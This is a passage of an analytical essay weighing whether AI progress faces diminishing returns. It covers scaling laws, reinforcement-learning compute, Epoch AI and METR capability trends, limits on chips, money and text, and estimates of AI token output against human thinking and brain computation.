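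Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, makes a more detailed case in her paper *On the slow death of scaling*. She sat on the AI100 panel, so her paper and the panel's report shouldn't count as two independent opinions. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarises her evidence. Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (internal numbers), outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also found that small models regularly beat larger, older ones in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

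These comparisons show that size is a poor guide to ability across generations. They don't measure what extra compute would add to a new model, because the training methods and data also changed. Measuring that would require comparing small and large models of the same generation. Better methods may even make big budgets more useful. In the toy model, a method that needs only a tenth of the compute adds a point of ability at every budget, so $10 billion buys a model that would previously have cost $100 billion.

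Hooker's other main point is that scaling laws reliably forecast only how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, while results on practical tasks are "murky or inconsistent". Buyers of compute have reason to worry about that, but returns can be unpredictable without being low. For example, GPT-5.2 was close to GPT-4 on text prediction but far ahead of it on long tasks.

### What the second premise assumes

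Even if all three premises are true, they show only that results don't grow in proportion to thinking, which is weaker than the conclusion. Results could still grow forever at a slower rate, for example with the square root of thinking.

The conclusion is also vague about what "further thinking" means, which could be ten times as many copies of today's model or one better model. A thousand weak chess players who confer about every move will still lose to a strong program, so low returns to more minds wouldn't show that better minds aren't worth having. Chollet's limit is on better minds, so it leaves open whether having more of them would be worthwhile.

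The second premise also has problems. Suppose machines do as much thinking as people, equally well and on the same subjects. Total thinking would double, and if results are proportional to thinking, science would make a year's progress in six months. That would be wonderful, but people would probably not notice the difference in everyday life.

Machine thinking has had little time to produce anything larger. Thompson assumes in his projections that machine output grows tenfold a year. At that rate, machines wrote nine tenths of all their tokens in the past twelve months, and half in the past four. A drug that a model suggested in that time would still be years from any patient. Altman said in the December 2025 interview that most people were still asking models the same sort of questions they had asked GPT-4, and that even if models stopped improving, the world would take a long time to use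 what they could already do.

Machine thinking also differs from human thinking in quality and purpose, but the first premise counts every token equally, whether it belongs to a proof, a wrong answer or another near-copy of a routine email. If machines devoted half as large a share of their thinking to research as people do, and their research thinking were half as good per token, then matching the total volume of human thinking would increase the world's research effort by only a quarter. The table extends this hypothetical case up to the hundredfold output that Altman predicted.

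| Machine thinking, compared with human | Pace of research if results are proportional to effort | Pace if results grow with the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 1 | × 1 |
| Equal | × 1.25 | × 1.1 |
| 10 times | × 3.5 | × 1.9 |
| 100 times | × 26 | × 5.1 |

When machine and human thinking are equal, the second premise implies that research is 25% faster, and only for as long as they have been equal. Nobody could reliably distinguish that from the roughly 10% in the last column, or from no change at all. The lack of visible change is therefore very weak evidence about returns at this stage. It is stronger evidence for someone who uses higher numbers because they think machine researchers are already as good as human ones and as well directed.

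The argument would be much stronger if machines did a hundred times as much thinking as humanity for a few years and research got no faster. At that level, even poor and badly aimed thinking should speed research up several times, whichever column is right. The remaining explanations would be that extra thinking is nearly worthless or that something other than thinking was limiting the results.

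## The case that progress lasts only while compute keeps multiplying

A third view is that bigger models and longer reasoning still improve AI, but each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the last. On this view, progress has looked steady because companies have multiplied their compute every year, and it will slow once they no longer can.

The view combines two claims, that compute has steeply diminishing returns and that it is the main source of progress. If only the first is true, progress would continue for some time after compute stopped growing.

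### The scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how well they predicted text they had not seen. The usual measure of error is the loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), so certainty in the right answer scores 0 and a one-in-seven chance scores about 1.9. As long as the developers matched the size of the model to the compute C, the average loss L followed a simple curve:

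L = (C₀/C)⁰·⁰⁵

Here C₀ is a constant. Researchers call a formula like this a scaling law. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times as much compute.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula that treats the size of the model and the amount of training text separately:

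L = 1.69 + 406/N⁰·³⁴ + 411/D⁰·²⁸

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens the model reads in training, and the compute needed is roughly 6 × N × D. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan's team had advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger, but Hoffmann's team found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that read 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and used about as much compute to train. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale, Epoch AI gives Chinchilla 111 points and Gopher 104, though the margins of error are wide.

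By Hoffmann's formula, Chinchilla's loss is 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between model size and training text, would lower it to 1.86. A model of unlimited size trained on the same text as Chinchilla would only reach 1.85, so adding compute without new text soon stops helping. No model could halve Chinchilla's loss, because half of 1.94 is far below the formula's floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited size and text. The tenfold increase in compute would remove about 29% of the loss above that floor.

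### Is that good or bad?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in January 2025 that these returns are extremely poor. He wrote that the well-known graphs of the scaling laws hide this by using logarithmic axes, cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner. If we define accuracy as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows with the 20th power of the accuracy. Computer scientists seldom call a problem tractable if the compute it requires grows even with the 11th power. Ord found the same pattern in OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. Each equal gain on a mathematics test required multiplying the compute by the same factor, which he compared to brute force.

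But a small fall in loss can matter a lot. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. According to Kaplan's law, an increase of that size cuts the loss by only 19%, yet the difference between those models was obvious to anyone who used them. Ord agrees that the progress was impressive. He thinks the scaling laws excited AI companies because a big company could afford even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits were vast.

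Ord is less convincing on better training methods. He used an estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, and objected that this doesn't change the shape of the curve. If a gain took ten times the compute before the improvement, it still does afterwards. That is true of any single improvement, but yearly savings compound, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips would move along the curve as if that stock tripled annually. His objection works only if methods would stop improving without more compute. They might slow down, since researchers find and test new methods by running experiments on the same scarce chips.

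### The cheap start of reinforcement learning

Since 2024 much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and a computer strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ord's preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* argues that these gains took little compute and that further gains of the same size will take more. RL training needs about 10,000 times as much compute to produce the improvement a model gets from 100 times as much inference compute.

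He derived this from two of OpenAI's charts for o1. Reasoning with 100 times as much compute raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute.

RL was still worth scaling up, because developers had been using almost no compute for it. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to teach a model to predict text and one unit for RL.

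| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 818% |

Each row brings the same gain in ability, but only the first few are cheap. Ord thought an xAI chart, which had no numbers on it, suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. He expected one more cheap tenfold increase from companies that hadn't reached that row. He estimated that matching the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with RL alone would take a million times Grok 4's training compute. That would mean replacing each chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres and running them on five years of the world's electricity.

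Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is thin. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from its charts, which contained few data points. In a separate study at a much smaller scale, one RL method improved results more than twice as steeply as another. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was such a small part of its costs.

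Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases in compute needed, so Ord's factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100 and his factor of a million to 1,000. A thousandfold increase is still a lot of compute, but it wouldn't require five years of the world's electricity.

Ord also expected most further gains to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they use a model. Epoch AI answers that the cost of reaching a given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a job that costs $50,000 at first might cost $500 two years later. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, adds that costs may be rising mostly because models take on bigger jobs, just as a person charges more for a week's work than for an hour's. Redwood illustrated this with invented data, so its argument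 explains how Ord could be wrong but doesn't show that he is.

### The measured trend

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The scale is fixed so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The original GPT-4 scores about 126. Over the longer period since 2020, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Dividing 14 by 0.7 gives 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

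That figure is best read as an upper limit, because it attributes to compute the gains from better methods, better data and longer reasoning. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took roughly ten times GPT-4's training compute and did not reason before answering. It scored 137, 11 points more than GPT-4, and some of those points must have come from two years of better methods. OpenAI's o1, which does reason before answering, had scored 142 two months earlier. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, or about 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute. Bigger training runs alone may therefore add less than half of the 20 points.

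The limit could also be too low if the largest runs have lately grown more slowly than fivefold a year. The largest run in Epoch AI's July 2026 figures was still Grok 4's, although that model was already a year old. Had the trend held, the largest run would have used five times as much compute. But developers disclose so little about their training runs that a larger one may be missing from the data.

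### What caused the acceleration

Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% around April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% around October 2024. Epoch AI's more detailed study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

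The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained much for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and RL works best. Epoch AI warns that progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

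Developers began using more RL, more inference compute and written reasoning within the same few months, so no one can tell from the data how much each contributed to the acceleration in progress. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Nobody can afford another millionfold increase. If the acceleration came from this increase, progress should slow down soon, but if it came from developers learning how to train models better, the faster pace could last much longer.

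More than a year after Ord's estimate, the aggregate measures show no slowdown, and at Anthropic progress has sped up again. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation which found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research.

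This allows a rough estimate of how much of the current pace compute can explain. Suppose growth in training compute caused all of Anthropic's earlier progress. If compute kept growing at the same rate and each tenfold increase helped as much as before, it would account for 1/1.9, or 53%, of the current pace. METR's margin of error, from 1.5 to 2.8 times, puts this share between 36% and 67%. Even on these assumptions, which favour compute, something else must account for the rest.

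There are good reasons to treat that estimate with caution. A better method can make each tenfold increase in compute produce a larger gain, and the AI that helps Anthropic's researchers runs on compute too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also cautioned that the index measures easily checked tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

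### One or two points for ten times the compute

Shukla's much bleaker estimate is that each tenfold increase in training compute now adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The estimated gain falls from about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP, around the scale of GPT-4, to 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than one beyond 10²⁷.

Much of this decline comes from the test having a maximum score. In Shukla's curve, each tenfold increase in compute divides the size of the next gain by 3.6. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, the gap between the model's score and the ceiling shrinks by the same factor. A model 4 points below the ceiling gains 2.9 points from ten times the compute and 0.8 from another tenfold increase, even though each increase removes 72% of the remaining avoidable mistakes. The underlying ability could be rising just as steadily as in the toy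 model from the first section.

Shukla also assumed much of the result by choosing an S-shaped curve. Real scores from two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, anchor the curve, and two points can't determine where it levels off. Shukla tried several other families of curves and took their agreement at high compute as a sign of robustness, but those curves all level off too.

Shukla also misapplies Hoffmann's law by using 0.34 as the exponent for compute, when in the formula it is the exponent for the number of parameters. If model size and the amount of training text grow together, the exponent for compute is only about 0.15. The published curve therefore doesn't follow from the scaling law, however well it fits the two models.

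Shukla is right that companies can't gain much more on MMLU-Pro. A customer whose work consists of similar questions has little reason to pay for a model with ten times the compute. The curve is much weaker evidence about how useful that model would be to customers with harder problems.

### Small improvements and long tasks

For long tasks, the last few percentage points of accuracy can be the most valuable. In the formula from Sinha and colleagues, halving a model's error rate per step doubles the length of task it finishes half the time. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles that length from 69 steps to 138, and raising it to 99.75% doubles it again.

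How much compute this takes depends on how quickly errors per step fall as compute grows. If they followed Kaplan's law for the loss, cutting them to a tenth would take 10²⁰ times as much compute, which is hopeless. If they fell as fast as the avoidable mistakes in Shukla's curve, about 64 times as much would be enough. Both estimates look like evidence of poor returns, but they imply very different compute requirements for long tasks.

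Sinha and colleagues tested models from two families, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models received every fact and every step of the plan, so the only difficulty was carrying it out. The benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. But the largest model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning. Each family included at most four sizes, too few to fit a scaling law, so the results don't establish which exponent is right.

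Real tasks are also less uniform than the formula assumes. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips at each step were the main problem, most tasks of similar length would have had mixed results. A longer time horizon may therefore come largely from learning to do new kinds of work, which small gains in accuracy wouldn't explain.

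Whatever the cause, time horizons have grown very fast. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update, which uses much longer tasks than before. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Lee gives o1's horizon in December 2024 as 40 minutes. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about sixtyfold in under two years.

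This was faster than METR's staff expected. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, she had guessed 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold a year, while training compute grows only fivefold. If the tenfold growth is attributed entirely to compute, the returns to training compute, measured in hours of human work, have been increasing. But hours are a doubtful unit of ability, for the reasons given in the first section.

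The gains vary by kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam adds that at OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Customers with messy work may therefore be getting much less from each tenfold increase in compute than the charts suggest.

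### How long compute can keep multiplying

Chip sales are growing too slowly to support the current growth in training compute indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so the share of new chips used by the largest runs doubles every year. If the largest run used 2% of new chips today, the largest run would need all of them in less than six years. The company training the model would have to take chips away from paying customers well before then.

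Companies still have some room to increase training compute. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. Running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, it could carry out about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many as were used to train Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that covers less than a year and a half of growth.

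Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about 14 months after the estimate. Hyperion would then be about 2.5 times the size of Colossus 2, but keeping up with the training trend would require 6.5 times as much compute over the same period. Developers can close part of the gap by linking sites or training for longer, but a run that takes too long may be out of date when it ends.

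Epoch AI estimates that a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the power use of a million American homes, takes 2.1 years to build. At fivefold annual growth, training compute increases 29-fold in that time. A company that wants to stay on the trend therefore has to start building for a run 29 times as large as its current one before it knows whether the next few models will be worth the money.

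Money may be the tighter limit. Chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so increasing training compute fivefold a year raises the cost of training about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $525 billion in five years and $80 trillion in nine, most of what the world produces in a year. Alphabet's total capital spending quadrupled between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.8-fold a year. With better chips, that buys roughly 2.7 times as much compute each year, close to the growth in chip sales. Spending on training can grow faster than the overall budget only by taking a larger share of it.

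Epoch AI nevertheless expects the trends to continue through 2030. Four more years of these trends would make the largest runs about 600 times as big and 150 times as expensive, while quarterly chip sales would grow about 40-fold. The share of new chips used by the largest runs would therefore have to rise 16-fold. The share could rise that much if it is small now, but it couldn't do so again.

Text is running short as well. Ord wrote in early 2025 that the indexed web held about 30 times as many unused tokens as a GPT-4-level model needed. Under Hoffmann's rule, the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so 30 times the text would suit a training run with 900 times GPT-4's compute. That is about 36 times Grok 4's compute, a level that training runs would reach in a little over two years if the trend continues. Ord thought good text would run out sooner, because much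 of the text on the web is poor.

This limit is less strict than it looks, since models can also learn from text that other models write. RL needs tasks with checkable answers rather than web pages, so the supply of good tasks could matter more than the supply of text. According to Infobae, METR found no sign that Anthropic would face a serious shortage of compute, data or new methods over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

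If growth in compute slows, the effect on progress depends on how much of that progress comes from better methods. The table starts from the current rate of 14 ECI points a year. In one column, all progress comes from growth in compute. In the other, better methods also cut the compute needed to a third each year, as in the estimate Ord used.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Time for a tenfold increase | Points a year if compute gets all the credit | Points a year if methods share it |
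|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold, as now | 1.4 years | 14 | 14 |
| 2.5-fold, like chip sales | 2.5 years | 8 | 10 |
| 1.49-fold, from better chips alone | 5.8 years | 3 | 8 |
| None | – | 0 | 6 |

Progress would end when compute stops growing only if better methods contributed nothing, which is hard to believe given the success of Chinchilla and the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Even if compute stopped growing entirely, the last column would still gain 6 points a year, about the pace of models without reasoning. That figure may be too high, because researchers would have less compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, or too low, because the threefold estimate predates most of the help that researchers now get from AI.

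## Whether AI already does more thinking than humanity

The argument that further machine thinking adds little starts from the premise that AI systems already think more than all people combined. Nobody can measure thinking directly, so the comparison needs a unit, and the result depends heavily on which unit is used. AI does about half a percent of humanity's thinking by one measure, and about 20 times as much thinking as all the world's researchers by another.

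### Words spoken and written

Altman's prediction that one company's models would soon produce more text than humanity was about the words people say and write. Thompson puts these at 16,000 per person per day. A 2007 study had found about that many spoken words alone. A replication in 2024, with 2,197 participants, lowered the spoken figure to about 13,000, and Thompson adds 3,000 for typing and other writing. At 1.33 tokens per word,

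16,000 × 1.33 × 8.3 billion people ≈ 176 trillion tokens a day.

AI was far below that until recently. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Altman wrote in February 2024 that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day and all people generated about 100 trillion. That put OpenAI at a thousandth of the human total. Two years later, Thompson projected that all AI models combined would pass humanity by June 2026.

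It is hard to tell whether AI already does more thinking than humanity. *AI Token Demand is Shattering Forecasts* (Kindig, 2026) put the world total in July at about 370 trillion tokens a day, more than twice the human figure. But that total includes the tokens models read as well as those they write. If someone pastes a 50-page contract into a chatbot and asks for a one-page summary, the contract makes up nearly all of the tokens.

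Google's much-quoted total has the same problem, because Google didn't say how many of the tokens its models wrote. According to The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply*, Pichai said that Google processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 107 trillion a day, up from 9.7 trillion a month two years earlier.

Thompson assumes that models read three tokens for every one they write. He gets a similar ratio by comparing OpenAI's output with Google's total, but this is weak evidence about either company. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) has better evidence from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. The average request there has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. Epoch AI rounds this to 8 to 1 for general use and takes 25 to 1 as typical for coding agents, which read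 a lot of code before changing a few lines. At 8 to 1, Google's models write about 12 trillion tokens a day.

The table applies all three ratios to three estimates of the world total. Two of the estimates come from the research firm Exponential View. Epoch AI cites it for 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month, while Kostov, in *The State of the AI Economy*, repeats a figure of 30 quadrillion a month from a newsletter's summary. Both could be right at different dates, since at tenfold growth a year the monthly total would rise from 13 to 30 quadrillion in a little over four months.

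| Source of estimate | Tokens processed a day | Written, at 3 to 1 | Written, at 8 to 1 | Written, at 25 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindig | 370 trillion | 93 trillion | 41 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Exponential View, via Epoch AI | 440 trillion | 110 trillion | 49 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Exponential View, via Kostov | 1,000 trillion | 250 trillion | 111 trillion | 38 trillion |

Only one of the nine results is above 176 trillion, and it combines the least reliable total with the least reliable ratio. If Kindig's total and Thompson's own ratio are right, AI was writing about half as much as people a month after the date Thompson had projected.

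Kindig's total may well be too low. Hale (2026), in *Today, the token economy is emerging*, reports that China uses more than 140 trillion tokens a day. Adding Google's 107 trillion and 40 trillion from Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, brings the sum to 287 trillion. That leaves only 83 trillion of Kindig's total for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and everyone else.

A newer and higher figure comes from SanDisk, a memory chip maker. Amir (2026), in *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate*, reports that AI now generates about five billion tokens a second, or 430 trillion a day. If models wrote that many, they passed humanity some time ago. But SanDisk's figure probably includes the tokens models read as well as those they write, since Exponential View's total of 40 quadrillion a quarter includes both and also comes to about five billion a second.

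AI should pass people in words fairly soon, if it has not already. Epoch AI finds that the available totals have grown about tenfold a year. Google's sales of model access to other businesses have grown more slowly, at about 4.7-fold a year. Thompson records 10 billion tokens a minute for the end of 2025, and AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* gives 32 billion for three quarters later. If Kindig's total grows at either of these rates, AI would pass 176 trillion in November or December 2026 at a ratio of 3 to 1, between March and July 2027 at 8 to 1, and no earlier than September 2027 at 25 to 1.

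If AI's total includes the tokens it reads, on the grounds that reading is a kind of thinking, then the human total should include reading and listening too. If every word that people say or write reaches one other person, humanity processes 352 trillion tokens a day, nearly the same as Kindig's 370 trillion. Lectures and television programmes reach many more people, so the real human total must be a good deal higher.

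### Words in people's heads

Most thoughts never become speech or writing. In a 2025 estimate of how many workers AI could replace, Epoch AI took the speed of human thinking to be about 380 words a minute. Someone who thought in words at that speed for 16 waking hours would get through 365,000 words, or 485,000 tokens. For the whole of humanity,

485,000 × 8.3 billion ≈ 4,000 trillion tokens a day.

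Everything people say and write comes to about 4% of that. Kindig's total and the 8 to 1 ratio imply that AI writes 41 trillion tokens, or about 1%. Even Kostov's figure of 1,000 trillion tokens, which includes all the input, is only a quarter.

The human figure is surely too high, since nobody thinks in words at full speed all day. If people thought in words a quarter of the time, the total would fall to 1,000 trillion tokens and AI's share would rise to 4%. AI's 41 trillion tokens would match humanity's inner speech only if the human figure were 100 times too high, which would mean the average person spent about ten minutes a day thinking in words.

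AI could still catch up by about 2030. Kindig quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast of 120 quadrillion tokens a month by mid-2030, or 4,000 trillion a day, though most would again be input. SanDisk forecasts 317 billion tokens a second in 2030, or 27,000 trillion a day. At 8 input tokens for every output token, about 3,000 trillion of those would be output.

The chips needed for AI to do more thinking than humanity may already exist. Epoch AI modelled the two main types of Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could write about 1,700 trillion tokens a day. With 128,000, they could write only about 43 trillion, because the model has to go back over everything it has read for every new token. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grows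 3.4-fold a year, so the higher figure would be nearly 6,000 trillion by the end of 2026. In principle, AI could soon produce more tokens than all human thinking amounts to, but only if most of these chips answered fairly short requests day and night.

### Brain computation

A different approach ignores words and compares the calculations in chips with those in brains. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a human brain. One of his methods starts from the brain's synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to one another. There are between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, the whole brain needs between

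10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match a human brain. This is roughly the speed of one H100, so by his central estimate each H100-equivalent matches one brain.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including about 4 million in the last quarter. Epoch AI reports that quarterly sales were growing 2.5-fold a year. If that trend has continued, companies sold about 5, 6 and 8 million in the next three quarters, bringing the total to about 40 million by the end of September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* separately reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which gives almost the same total.

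| Operations per second in one brain | Brains that 40 million H100-equivalents match | People for each machine brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 4 billion | 2 |
| 10¹⁵ | 40 million | 200 |
| 10¹⁷ | 400,000 | 20,000 |

By the central estimate, the world's AI chips have half a percent of the computing power of the world's brains. Even at the very bottom of Carlsmith's range they have only about half. (An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, which companies now use widely for running models. If 8 bits were enough to imitate a brain, the bottom of the range would come close to parity.)

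The table also overstates how much the chips compute, because it assumes that all of them run at full speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when they are delivered, and many wait months for installation. With a delay of one quarter, about 31 million H100-equivalents would have been in use at the end of September. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that chips running language models achieve perhaps 5% to 30% of their top speed. At that rate, the 31 million would match between 1.5 and 9 million brains, or one brain for every 900 to 5,000 people.

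Many of those chips also do things that few people would call thinking. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute, including OpenAI and Anthropic, together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' language models, generated pictures and video, or chose which posts and ads to show people.

Equal computing power wouldn't mean equal thinking. Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough to match a brain with the right software, and for many tasks nobody has written that software. For other tasks, computers need far less computation than brains do. A pocket calculator, for example, beats any person at long division while using a tiny fraction of a brain's operations.

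### Seven million digital workers

Measuring by tokens and measuring by brain operations give very different answers, which are easier to compare for a single company. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalent "digital workers" OpenAI could run for tasks that AI can already do.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day, using two methods. One began with media reports, from which it worked out that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token, which gives very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The other method began with the number of messages ChatGPT sent, about 4 billion a day. At an average of 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for businesses that use the model through their own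 software brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates to get a median of 19 trillion.

It then converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first uses a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens match the thinking of about 80 million workers. The second uses METR's tests, in which GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, so OpenAI has the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

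Epoch AI's overall median estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom, so 7 million is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

An estimate based on the brain's computation is much smaller. Spread over a day, 10²⁵ operations come to about 10²⁰ a second, enough for roughly 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its main estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger.

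The gap arises because brains use far more computation per token. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs nearly 10²⁰ operations in 24 hours. If a person thinks through 240,000 tokens at work that day, each token takes about 360 trillion operations, or 600 to 3,600 times as many as GPT-5 uses. Comparing tokens therefore makes AI look hundreds of times larger relative to humanity than comparing operations does.

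The conversion from finished work seems best for this question, since it doesn't assume that a machine token is worth as much as a human one. It does assume that other work resembles METR's software tasks. Epoch AI notes that the exchange rate varies a lot, and GPT-5, for example, can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would think through. At the METR rate, the 41 trillion tokens that AI writes each day equal the work of 5 million to 51 million people, which is well under 1% of humanity.

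### Research thinking

The premise looks much more plausible if AI is compared only with researchers. UNESCO counted nearly 9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018. At 240,000 tokens each per working day, they think about 2 trillion tokens a day. AI generates about 20 times as many, or about 7 times as many at the least favourable ratio of input to output, 25 to 1.

But very little of what AI writes is research. Most people use chatbots for everyday questions, and much of Google's output consists of short summaries above its search results. To match the researchers in tokens, AI would have to devote about 5% of its output to research. There is no good figure for the actual share, which could be higher or lower.

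The METR conversion makes the target harder to reach. If a day of skilled work takes between 800,000 and 8 million machine tokens, matching 9 million researchers would take between 7 and 72 trillion tokens a day. At the low end, research would need 18% of AI's daily output. At the high end, even AI's entire daily output of 41 trillion tokens would not be enough.

Researchers also spend part of their eight-hour day teaching, sitting in meetings and waiting for equipment. If only a third of their working time is research thinking, AI has to produce only a third as many tokens to match them. This supports the premise, but the uncertainty in the METR rate weakens it more.

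### Whether a token is a thought

All the comparisons in words treat tokens as roughly equal in value. This is badly wrong for tokens processed, because agents repeatedly reread the same text. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and works through 50 steps. At each step it reads everything so far and writes 400 new tokens. By the end it has processed about 1.5 million tokens, although it was given only 20,000 and wrote another 20,000.

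Real agents behave much like this. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter came from cached prompts, which are text the model had already processed and whose results were stored. El Universal's *25 veces no es 25 por ciento* gives a lower share, about 70%. At one call-centre consultancy, 96% of what its coding agents read was old conversation. Agents have also overtaken people on OpenRouter, where their traffic in August 2026 was about five times that of people, so the total number of tokens processed worldwide is becoming a worse measure of thinking.

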